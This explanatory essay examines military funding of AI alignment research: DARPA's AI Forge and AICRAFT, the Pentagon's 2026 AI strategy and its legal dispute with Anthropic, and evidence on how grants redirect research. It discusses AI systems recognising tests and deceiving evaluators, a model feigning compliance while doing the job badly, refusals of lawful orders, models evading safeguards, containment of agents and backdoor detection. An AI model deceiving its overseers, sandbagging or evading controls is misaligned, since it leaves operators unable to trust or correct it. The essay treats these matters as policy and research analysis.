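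Some challenges use terms from alignment research. DARPA wants models that avoid "goal misgeneralization", which it defines as a learned capability that works in training and fails badly in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for a system that stays capable in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a drone might learn to find lost hikers in a training area where every hiker has a red tent. Elsewhere, it might fly skillfully to red tents and ignore the hikers. A drone that crashed because it had never encountered snow would also fit DARPA's definition, even if its goal was correct. A team could therefore make good progress on the problem as DARPA defines it by making models more reliable in unfamiliar conditions, while learning little about wrong goals.

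DARPA's concerns about deception are closer to those of an AI company's safety team. DARPA notes that a capable agent may recognize a test and behave differently in it, which would make the results a poor guide to its behavior in use. It asks for tests that change as the systems change, attempts to provoke deception, and estimates of rare but catastrophic failures as well as average performance.

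AI Forge includes scalable oversight under the evaluation of scientific discoveries. If an AI system proposes a new material and no human expert can follow its reasoning, someone still has to decide whether to believe it. DARPA suggests combining expert judgment with AI judges and testing whether those judges are reliable. Alignment researchers need the same methods to check whether an advanced system is behaving well. A method that works for chemistry might not work for this, because a laboratory can eventually test a material, while there may be no comparable experiment for a system's motives. Still, the research would be useful, and it seems unlikely to benefit only the military.

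DARPA also shares the basic assumption of AI control as alignment researchers understand it, that an agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's. In its containment challenge, DARPA asks for limits that would hold even if they do. One proposed use is to stop an agent from leaking data between classification levels. Bell and LaPadula wrote their rules in the 1970s to prevent the same kind of leak, but they expected it to come from a planted program rather than the assistant itself.

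### The customer's assumptions

DARPA asks for evidence of a model's "inherent adherence to operator intent", which alignment researchers call intent alignment. A planning system ordered to cut a town's power could still warn the commander first, since DARPA wants models to seek human guidance when the stakes are high. But if the system refused after the commander confirmed the order, it would be deviating from the operator's intent. DARPA has a separate challenge for detecting such deviations and correcting them while the system runs.

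A tool for that purpose couldn't distinguish a conscientious refusal from a malfunction unless its designers had thought about the difference, and none of the fifteen challenges requires them to. The report also doesn't address operators who give unlawful orders, though the records that DARPA wants agents to keep might show afterwards who was to blame. Officers answer for their orders, so an armed force naturally wants machines that carry them out. As a result, a researcher who thinks the operator may be the source of the danger will find nothing in the program to apply for.

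A continual learning system keeps learning from new data while in use, and DARPA's report "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". DARPA argues that periodically retraining a model is often too slow when an enemy changes tactics. The challenge is then to keep attackers from corrupting what the system learns.

That is a real problem, but alignment researchers have an earlier one, which arises even if nobody attacks the system. A system that keeps learning after it passes its tests is no longer quite the system that the testers examined. A team could reasonably conclude that some systems should stop learning before anyone relies on them, but DARPA had already closed the question of whether they should.

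Several other challenges rest on the premise that the mission must continue. DARPA wants containment that doesn't reduce "mission effectiveness", corrections that don't reduce "mission performance", and a team of agents that can achieve its main objectives even after an enemy has taken over some of them. Many alignment researchers consider it safest to stop everything and investigate when an agent is hijacked, but a unit under fire might lose people if its machines did that. DARPA does allow for pausing an agent, and companies dislike slow safeguards too, so this premise is less specific to the military than the first two. It could still lead researchers to discard slow safeguards that would work well in a hospital or a research laboratory.

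### The second list

By late November, the program's website had a new list of nine challenges, replacing the earlier fifteen. The headings below come from GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

| Topic | Challenges in the first list | Challenges in the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | Predict emerging failure; establish causal accountability |
| Control | 5 | Enforce authorized bounds; verify steerability as objectives and conditions change; control autonomous R&D and experimentation |
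| Robustness | 5 | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries; sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption |
| Assurance | None | Verify scientific outputs of AI systems that exceed human expertise; maintain defensible mission assurance over time |

The new topic, assurance, covers the evidence that a system deserves continued trust on a particular mission, which was scattered across the first list. Interpretability has narrowed to whether people can detect a failure early, find its cause and correct it. A researcher who wanted to study how a model represents ideas when nothing is going wrong would have to present that work as preparation for a failure.

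Other changes bring the list closer to alignment researchers' main worries. AI systems that do research autonomously were an example in the first list, but now have their own control challenge. The question of continued trust also fits the objection to continual learning, which no longer appears in any heading. The word "available" covers whether the system would stay running, which the proofs for LOCK left out in the 1980s.

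The shift in the headings from "intent" to "authorized" and "authority" may be only stylistic, so the pace of revision is firmer evidence. A one-year project will outlast the list it was written for, and probably the next one too. A doctoral student who needs five years will see about ten lists, so a supervisor who depends on AI Forge would be wise to choose a topic that will still fit the list after several changes of title.

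### AICRAFT

A few months before the first list appeared, DARPA funded AICRAFT, a much smaller experiment with alignment researchers. The software company AE Studio ran it and took applications until March 27, 2026. The experiment was based on a guess that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them. AE Studio planned to choose six people and give each a team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would supply the idea, spend about four hours in total guiding the team, and receive $1,000. The most promising pilots could continue for three months.

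AE Studio judged the proposals itself and allowed any approach. It wanted risky ideas that would otherwise go untested, including ones that an employer or ordinary funder wouldn't support. This arrangement was nearly the reverse of AI Forge, because the researchers brought the questions and the patron supplied the labor. Six such pilots would count as growth rather than redirection by the definition used here. DARPA's influence would come later, when it decided which ideas deserved more money.

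AE Studio's larger hope was that successful pilots would justify government spending on alignment at a scale philanthropy can't reach. It argued that armed forces need alignment more than most customers do, since they can't use a system that hides its objectives or behaves unpredictably in new conditions. People argued far more about that hope than about the twelve weeks of engineering.

### Whether to take the money

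AE Studio advertised AICRAFT on an online forum where many alignment researchers write, and a reader who opposes war objected that it had no place there. The reader argued that armed forces are the most likely to misuse AI and to build dangerous systems on purpose, and that aligning AI with a military only helps that military build more dangerous systems. The reader wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, including respect for peace and law. Defenders of the program replied that the work was basic research, and that the Pentagon would build AI whether or not alignment researchers helped.

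DARPA's account of AI Forge supports part of the objection. The program's hypothesis is that research on these topics can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. If commanders now hold back because AI is unreliable, they will use it more as it becomes more reliable. To take invented numbers, suppose research halves the accidents per mission, and commanders who trust the machines more then fly three times as many missions. Total accidents would rise by half, so safer machines needn't reduce harm. The effect would also depend on what the missions were and whether people would otherwise have flown them with something worse.

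Open publication is a bigger problem for the objection. If a researcher publishes a method for finding hidden goals in a model, the Pentagon can use it for free, even if a philanthropist funded the work. Refusing a DARPA grant can change which questions a researcher works on, but it can't stop the military from using the published answers. Some people would refuse anyway because they don't want to work for an institution whose wars they think are wrong. One defender called this moral purity without causal reasoning. That is unfair to people who believe, as many moral traditions hold, that taking part in a wrong matters apart from its effects.

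The defense of AICRAFT as basic research is weaker than it sounds. The program fell under budget category 6.1, and its defenders compared it to an NSF grant, but the Pentagon confines even 6.1 money to fields related to long-term national security needs. The 6.1 label is a fairly good sign that researchers will be able to publish, but it is little guide to who will use the results, as the Army's interest in Stanford's disordered semiconductors showed. People can also oppose Pentagon funding without wanting all basic alignment research to stop, although one defender suggested otherwise.

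The defenders' strongest argument is that if alignment researchers stay away, the Pentagon will carry on without them and its systems will be much worse. It surely would carry on, but its systems would not necessarily be much worse. If other people could do the work equally well, it would make little difference whether any one researcher accepted or refused. If alignment researchers are hard to replace, the Pentagon would lose something when they refused, but their other projects would also lose something when they accepted. AICRAFT took four hours away from other work. An AI Forge project requires at least a fifth of its leader's time for a year, and might take all of its students' time.

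History only partly supports the claim that armed forces will insist on alignment because they need it. The Pentagon paid for years of research on provably secure computers, but its buyers often waived or weakened the security requirement. The later HACMS program shows that military demand for security can be real, but the aim there was to stop outsiders from seizing a helicopter, which is in the operator's interest. The Pentagon has a much weaker incentive to pay for systems that resist the operator.

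One of the defenders dismissed the idea of giving AI moral principles as a wish, not a technical proposal. DARPA's In the Moment program is evidence against this. Its contractors adjusted how much weight a language model gave to moral desert, and this changed which casualty the model treated first. Nobody knows how to make either moral principles or obedience dependable in a very capable system. Both are research problems, but AI Forge funds only the work on obedience.

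Other readers asked AE Studio more practical questions, such as who would own the code and what they would have to clear before publishing. The answers can matter more than who the patron is. A researcher who has a firm right to publish and works on their own question gives up fairly little by taking DARPA's money for two weeks. Someone who builds a laboratory on that money and later dislikes the terms will need another source of funding and computing power, as Adleman had when he turned down the NSA.

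## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, the same month as the workshop that produced AI Forge's first challenges, the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy. While AI Forge would pay researchers to make models easier to control, the Pentagon told officials in the strategy to adopt models faster and to stop accepting suppliers' limits on lawful use. Within two months, the demand to drop those limits had led to a public break with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

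### The January strategy

The strategy is a six-page memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, mentions the alignment of AI systems only once in the memorandum, where it tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, estimate either risk or specify when a model would be too badly aligned to use. Armed forces always accept some imperfect equipment, so the instruction could be fairly ordinary, but officials could also use it to excuse fielding a model that is known to pursue the wrong goals.

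The memorandum is ambiguous about testing. It tells officials to "eliminate blockers" to a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean officials should remove obstacles to testing, since data sharing and hiring are on the same list and the Pentagon clearly wants more of both. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the Pentagon sees testing itself as an obstacle. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The Pentagon also wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for testing in either case.

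The strategy requires models to be free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and within 180 days every contract for AI services was to allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon must also avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and officials had 90 days to set benchmarks for "objectivity". The Pentagon seems to object to values that a supplier has chosen. It evidently accepts some tuning of a model's values, because DARPA's In the Moment program did this.

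### Contract terms, safeguards and trained values

An intelligence analyst might ask a model to combine purchased location records, social media posts and license plate images into a profile of every adult in a city. A contract, a safeguard or the model's own training might prevent this. Accounts of the Anthropic dispute often confuse the three. The limits in dispute were contract terms, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, for example, refers to Anthropic's refusal to remove "safety limitations from Claude", which sounds like a change to the model.

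The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) distinguishes between the three and describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies.

| | What it is | On Claude Gov | Effect on the analyst's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A usage policy that customers accept | Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or see how the Pentagon used the model | None, unless Anthropic heard about it some other way |
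| Safeguards | Software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and could not intervene | Perhaps a high score in a log |
| Trained values | What the model has learned to do or decline | The order gives few details | The model might comply, ask questions or refuse |

Only a model's trained values are a matter of alignment. A contract can forbid a use however well or badly the model is aligned, and changing the contract does not alter the model. According to the order, Anthropic's training aims to make Claude follow "human values and intentions", a phrase that covers both value learning and intent alignment.

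The distinction also affects how to fix a refusal. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and government lawyers later cited this as a reason for distrust. The order doesn't specify whether training or safeguards caused the refusals. Changing the contract alone probably wouldn't have stopped them. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable.

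### From negotiation to blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the two began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million personnel access to leading models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

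Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Better alignment research might eventually resolve the objection about reliability, but not the one about surveillance, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance easier.

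On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and demanded that Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, while accepting that the Pentagon and not private companies makes military decisions. The government then took these steps:

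- On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out.
- The same day Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.
- On March 3 Hegseth made the designation formal.
- On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

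Negotiations had not quite ended. On March 4 Michael sent Amodei a message that said "I think we are very close here".

Two days earlier Michael had written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. In it he accused Anthropic of hostility in the press, of seeking an "approval role in the operational decision chain", and of being able to disable or alter Claude during an operation. The charge about approval rested on a December 2025 meeting at which, Michael said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to dislike the arrangement, since a commander in combat can't wait for a company to respond. The charge about disabling Claude was much weaker, because Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon was using it, and the government's lawyers eventually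 stopped arguing otherwise.

### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First decision | March 26: suspended the government's measures | April 8: left the exclusion in force |
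| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |

In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. The court also accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

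A month later the appeals court's majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in Pentagon systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, two judges had focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Neomi Rao, calling Claude "a fundamental black box". The district court had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because every competing model is a black box too.

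By the summer, the government's case had shifted from contract terms toward the values Anthropic trains into its models. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments. The district court answered that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before use, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss such a change. The lack of evidence was a good reason to rule against the government, but it doesn't establish that the tests work. TrojAI's detectors were inadequate for large language models, and a capable agent may recognize a test. If the Pentagon could verify a model's values, it would not have to trust the supplier as much.

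On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore remained in force going into December, although the district court had ruled against the wider federal ban.

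Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Yet news reports cited in the August order indicate that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model in the spring.

### Whether a military model may refuse

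Neither court had to decide what a model should do when given a lawful order it judges harmful. The government's argument about contracts applies here too, perhaps with more force. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a company's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects in more measured terms to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a similar position in March, telling employees that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript that Techdirt quotes.

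This is a strong argument against a supplier that wants to approve each operation. It is weaker against a limit the supplier announces before the sale, because the government can buy from someone else, as it did. It also depends on elected officials having already decided what is lawful. If Congress has never considered what AI can do with purchased data, "any lawful use" leaves the decision mostly to the Pentagon's lawyers.

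A contract at least states its limits openly. Values trained into a model are harder to inspect, and the supplier may not know exactly how the model will apply them. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instill good judgment, according to Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*. Sibarium, a critic, objects that apart from a few firm prohibitions, the constitution gives the model remarkable leeway over whether to comply. A commander could reasonably want to know in advance what such a model would refuse. (The court's account of Claude Gov does not explain how far the constitution applied to it.)

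The argument for allowing refusal is that training a model to obey any lawful order can easily become training it to obey any order. A soldier has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order. A model that obeys every lawful order and refuses the rest has to tell which are lawful, so it needs some judgment of its own and will sometimes be wrong. If its designers avoid this by training it to accept the operator's word that an order is lawful, it will obey unlawful orders as well.

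Scale makes this more serious. A government once needed hundreds of people to compile a file on every adult in a city, and any of those workers could have objected, resigned or told a reporter. With an obedient model, a handful of people might be enough, which would remove a practical check on breaking the law even if the law stayed the same.

Refusals also have drawbacks. A model might misjudge an urgent order because it lacks the commander's secret information. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could try to cause one, for example by painting hospital markings on an ammunition store. And a model that pretended to comply while doing the job badly would be worse than one that refused, because nobody would know to look for another way to get the job done.

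These drawbacks weigh most heavily against broad or hidden refusals. A model could decline a narrow, published class of orders, give its reason and refer the order to a second officer. The Pentagon could test this behavior before buying, and people could still carry out the order by other means. This would preserve much of the safeguard, but it wouldn't suit a weapon that has to act within seconds, and it would fail if the second officer approved everything. Because the January strategy demands freedom for lawful uses, a model that refused lawful but harmful orders would conflict with it, while one that refused only clearly unlawful orders would not obviously do so.

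No public evidence shows that the dispute has led any company to retrain its models to be more obedient. The eight agreements show only that suppliers accepted the Pentagon's contract terms. The "objectivity" benchmarks could affect training more directly because a company would need a model that satisfies them to win a sale. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, describes the documents that encode a model's values as the "highest-leverage point" of alignment and warns that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. A large customer can pressure companies to change those contents without legislation.

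### The military's own need for alignment

Armed forces need alignment for reasons unrelated to restraining them. The August order notes that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Under the January strategy, the Pentagon plans to use AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that some research suggests models in military decision-making roles favor rapid escalation when time is short. A planning system that leaned toward striking first would badly serve a commander trying to contain a border clash, even if every option it proposed was legal.

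Neglecting alignment could slow the Pentagon down, which weakens the strategy's case for treating speed and alignment as a trade-off. If a system fails badly in its first month, commanders may stop using it, and the Pentagon could lose more time than proper tests would have taken. But this argument mainly supports intent alignment, not value learning.

The bill that Vincent describes responds to part of this need. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in the fall of 2026. It would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, and would give the defense secretary 180 days to write the detailed rules. In June Jackson, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, had proposed voluntary guidance in the House on the same subject. The Senate bill adds compulsory reporting:

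- Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took autonomous actions unprompted.
- They would have to confirm at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.
- They would have 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights.
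- They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model, counted from when they found it to be material.

The reports on model behavior would give the Pentagon evidence about alignment that it now gets only from its own tests or from suppliers who volunteer it. Officials could also use the reports to compare suppliers based on evidence rather than trust. As Vincent describes it, though, the bill covers dangers from suppliers and their models but does not similarly require reports on what military operators ask the models to do.

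## Who else funds alignment, and how much money moves researchers

The Pentagon can put pressure on AI companies as a customer, but it would be a small funder of alignment research. If AI Forge made ten awards of $2 million a year, it would spend $20 million a year in a field led by some of the world's richest companies. That seems too little to redirect alignment research as a whole. The same money could have more influence at universities, which have much less funding for this work and often lack the computing power and model access that a funder can arrange.

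### What the totals count

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety and security in 2025. The next three figures below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and the last from the UK AI Security Institute.

| Funder | Latest figure | What it counts |
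|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | Money it directed |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million in 2026 | Planned donations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million in 2026 | Planned grants |
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million in its first round | Alignment grants, paid for by governments, companies and philanthropies |

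Adding these figures up would give a misleading total because they cover different years, and some include security work or training programs as well as research. They also go out of date quickly. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, a pace that would add about $354 million over 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. At $1.33 to the pound, that single grant is about as large as the whole first round of the UK project.

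AI companies probably spend more on alignment than all these funders together, but any figure depends on what one counts. Training a model to follow instructions is both alignment research and product development. Safety experiments run on the same chips as a company's other work, which makes their cost hard to separate. Counting only the people who study how models might deceive their users would give a much lower figure than counting everyone who works on a model's behavior.

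Philanthropic money for alignment also depends increasingly on how well AI companies do. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan describes a possible next wave of giving, worth $40 billion a year, that depended on two stock market listings. If even 1 percent of that reached alignment, it would exceed Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025, and defense money would matter less.

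Funding from other sources could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose some 80 percent of their value within two years. Chen suspects that several major funders have much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash would not necessarily reduce the Pentagon's budget, so DARPA could become a much more important funder without spending more.

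The alternative to defense money is not free of interests either. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it and its partner Good Ventures donate their equity in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to keep their AI policy grants independent of any stake in the companies that policy would affect.

### A civilian agency with a security remit

The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology ministry, launched its Alignment Project in 2025. The project is a useful comparison with AI Forge. By February 2026 it supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and those in the first round averaged about £450,000. According to DIGIT, the project also offers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors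 can fund startups through it.

Partners in the UK government's Alignment Project include Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, several philanthropic funders, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. None of the named partners is a military or intelligence agency. OpenAI later contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, and Microsoft also joined. A good part of the funding therefore comes from companies whose models are the subject of the research.

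The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges. The first, AI control, is to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security even if they try to. The second is to design systems that do not try to take such actions. The institute expects contributions from fields including cognitive science, learning theory and information theory, so a theorist without a demonstration could apply.

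The British and American programs have much in common. The UK project aims for systems that stay under human control and act as people intend, which fits intent alignment more easily than value learning. The UK government also presents alignment as a way to remove a barrier to adopting AI, much as DARPA does. Armed forces are therefore not alone in preferring controllable systems. If civilian governments would have paid for most of the same work on control, crediting AI Forge with all of it would exaggerate the military's influence. But AI Forge differs most in its assumptions about commanders, missions and enemies, which the two British challenges do not mention.

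### The price of a new topic

The best-known estimate of how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics comes from Myers, who used data on how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. Most NIH grants are open to almost any biomedical proposal, but the agency also issues targeted calls, with money set aside for a particular subject. Scientists whose past work is far from that subject have to change direction to apply, so Myers could use the pattern of applications to estimate how much money makes up for the distance.

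Myers measured the distance between each call and each scientist's past work by comparing the text of the call with the scientist's publications. The method gives most weight to rare terms, because two papers that both discuss dengue virus have more in common than two that both mention cells. Among about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, the scientist applied in only about 1 in 1,800. Myers then estimated how much more likely scientists were to apply when a call offered more money, and when it was closer to their past work, allowing for the extra competitors that more money attracts.

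Similarity mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary from the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, reports that being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

The 2018 version of the study estimated that moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation, a small change in practice, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. The scientist could next test a dengue vaccine on monkeys, or move slightly further away and test a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. It would take roughly the fourfold increase to make the second option as attractive as the first.

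At that price, $20 million a year would move twenty scientists by one small step. But the estimate may be too high for alignment. Biomedical researchers often have to buy new equipment when they change topics, and a single instrument can cost more than $100,000. An alignment researcher may need only different software and some months of reading. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio. If scientists had good reasons to avoid those topics, the estimate would include the money needed to overcome their reluctance. However, many people chose alignment because they worry about a particular danger, and no plausible grant would persuade some of them to work on another.

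### Winners and losers

Newer studies track what scientists publish after a call for proposals, and their results at first seem to conflict. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared funded American scientists with similar scientists and found that the funded group moved closer to the topics of their grants. The largest effect came from ARPA-E, an energy agency modeled on DARPA that explicitly tries to attract newcomers. General calls from the NSF had a smaller effect.

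RoRI, a research institute that studies funding, found no clear evidence in *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* that targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland shift researchers' topics more than open grants do. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus, but the changes across everything the same scientists published were gradual and limited. Researchers can apparently do the work a targeted grant pays for and continue their other work much as before.

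A study of grants from a Swedish foundation suggests how both results could be right. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) compared winners of the foundation's targeted calls with rejected applicants and with similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved toward the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no more than rejected applicants.

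Writing a proposal might itself change someone's research, since it requires reading, new ideas and new collaborators. If so, a funder influences many more people than it pays, and the nearly 130 responses to AI Forge's request for information could matter more than ten awards. Alternatively, people may apply because they are already moving toward a topic, in which case the call redirected few of them. Mancuso and Broström say they have not definitively separated these two explanations. The same doubt affects the study of energy research, because the funded scientists may already have wanted to change topics when the scientists they were matched with did not.

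Some evidence suggests that the effects of targeted funding fade. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) reports Myers's finding that winners of targeted NIH grants first published work close to the topic of the call, then drifted away after a few years. A defense agency that wanted to change alignment research permanently would therefore probably have to keep paying researchers, or train people who had never worked on anything else.

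### Does defense money drive out private research?

Defense money could also affect alignment research by changing how much other funders spend. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research and development led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. If companies instead cut their own research when the government paid for it, defense patronage would mainly change who funds the research rather than how much gets done.

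Such a study is difficult because governments may support industries that were about to grow anyway. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defense research spending, which depend more on wars and threats than on a particular industry's prospects. They applied the method to industries in many rich countries and to individual French firms, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual program.

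Applying the percentages directly to alignment would still be a mistake. Suppose a government spends $100 million on research in some industry and companies spend $1 billion. By the study's estimate, if the government spent another $10 million, companies would spend another $50–60 million. AI companies probably would not respond so strongly to a small university program whose results they can read for free. The study also measured how much companies spent, not which questions they studied. If private money follows defense money into the same topics, it could strengthen redirection even though nobody has lost funding.

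Philanthropies might behave differently from companies because many look for neglected problems. If DARPA paid for more work on AI control, a foundation could move money to value learning. That would partly cancel any redirection of the field as a whole, although individual researchers would still have changed what they work on. The NSF's director proposed a similar division of labor with the NSA for cryptography in 1978.

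### Ten awards of $2 million

The importance of AI Forge's $20 million depends on what one compares it with. No published total exists for alignment research at universities, so the following calculation rests on assumptions, some of them little better than guesses:

- Universities receive a quarter of Coefficient Giving's $351 million, or about $88 million a year.
- The UK project's first round goes entirely to universities over two years, which comes to about $18 million a year.
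- American universities receive half of the money from both sources.
- Companies spend $1 billion a year on alignment.
- The total for all alignment research also includes the rest of Coefficient Giving's money and $60 million from Longview.

| Compared with | Yearly funding without AI Forge | AI Forge's share once added |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research at all universities | $106 million | 16% |
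| Alignment research at American universities | $53 million | 27% |
| All alignment research | $1.43 billion | 1.4% |

AI Forge's share of academic funding worldwide depends heavily on the assumption about how much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to universities. The share would fall from 16 percent to 9 if universities received half of that money, and rise to 24 percent if they received an eighth. Awards at the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million would reduce the 16 percent to 12. AI Forge's share of funding for the whole field is less sensitive to the assumptions, staying below 3 percent for any level of company spending from $300 million to $3 billion.

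Even 27 percent is far from the near-monopoly that defense-related agencies had on funding for university physics in the early 1950s. A professor who disliked DARPA's terms could go elsewhere. But this depends on the other funders staying rich. If an AI crash reduced Coefficient Giving's university grants by 80 percent and everything else stayed the same, AI Forge's share of academic funding would rise from 16 to 36 percent. (Grants would probably not fall as fast as share prices, since foundations can draw on savings and honor existing commitments.)

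### Students, computing power and access to models

A DARPA grant offers little to a researcher in a company lab, who has a salary and usually works on the company's own models. But a university professor has to raise money for students and equipment, and one large award can pay for most of a small group.

Grants probably have their longest effect on students, who have no laboratory to refit or earlier specialty to abandon and may spend a career using methods they learned for a thesis. Mancuso and Broström (2023) mention the concern that students who depend entirely on a supervisor's grants may get locked into projects that leave too little room to explore. If each of ten awards supported four students, forty people would enter alignment through topics DARPA had chosen. That is a noticeable number in a young field, though the awards would be enlarging the field if those students would otherwise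 have studied something unrelated.

The evidence about younger researchers is mixed. In the Swedish data, the lack of a shift toward the call was particularly striking among junior winners. But these scientists could win their own grants, and a doctoral student whose supervisor holds the grant has less freedom to ignore its topic.

Defense money is more important when computing power is counted along with the awards. If each AI Forge team also received $1 million worth of computing, the program would provide $30 million a year, and its share of academic funding in the example would rise from 16 to 22 percent. Counting the UK's cloud credits would lower that share only slightly, since even the full £5 million would average about £83,000 for each of 60 projects.

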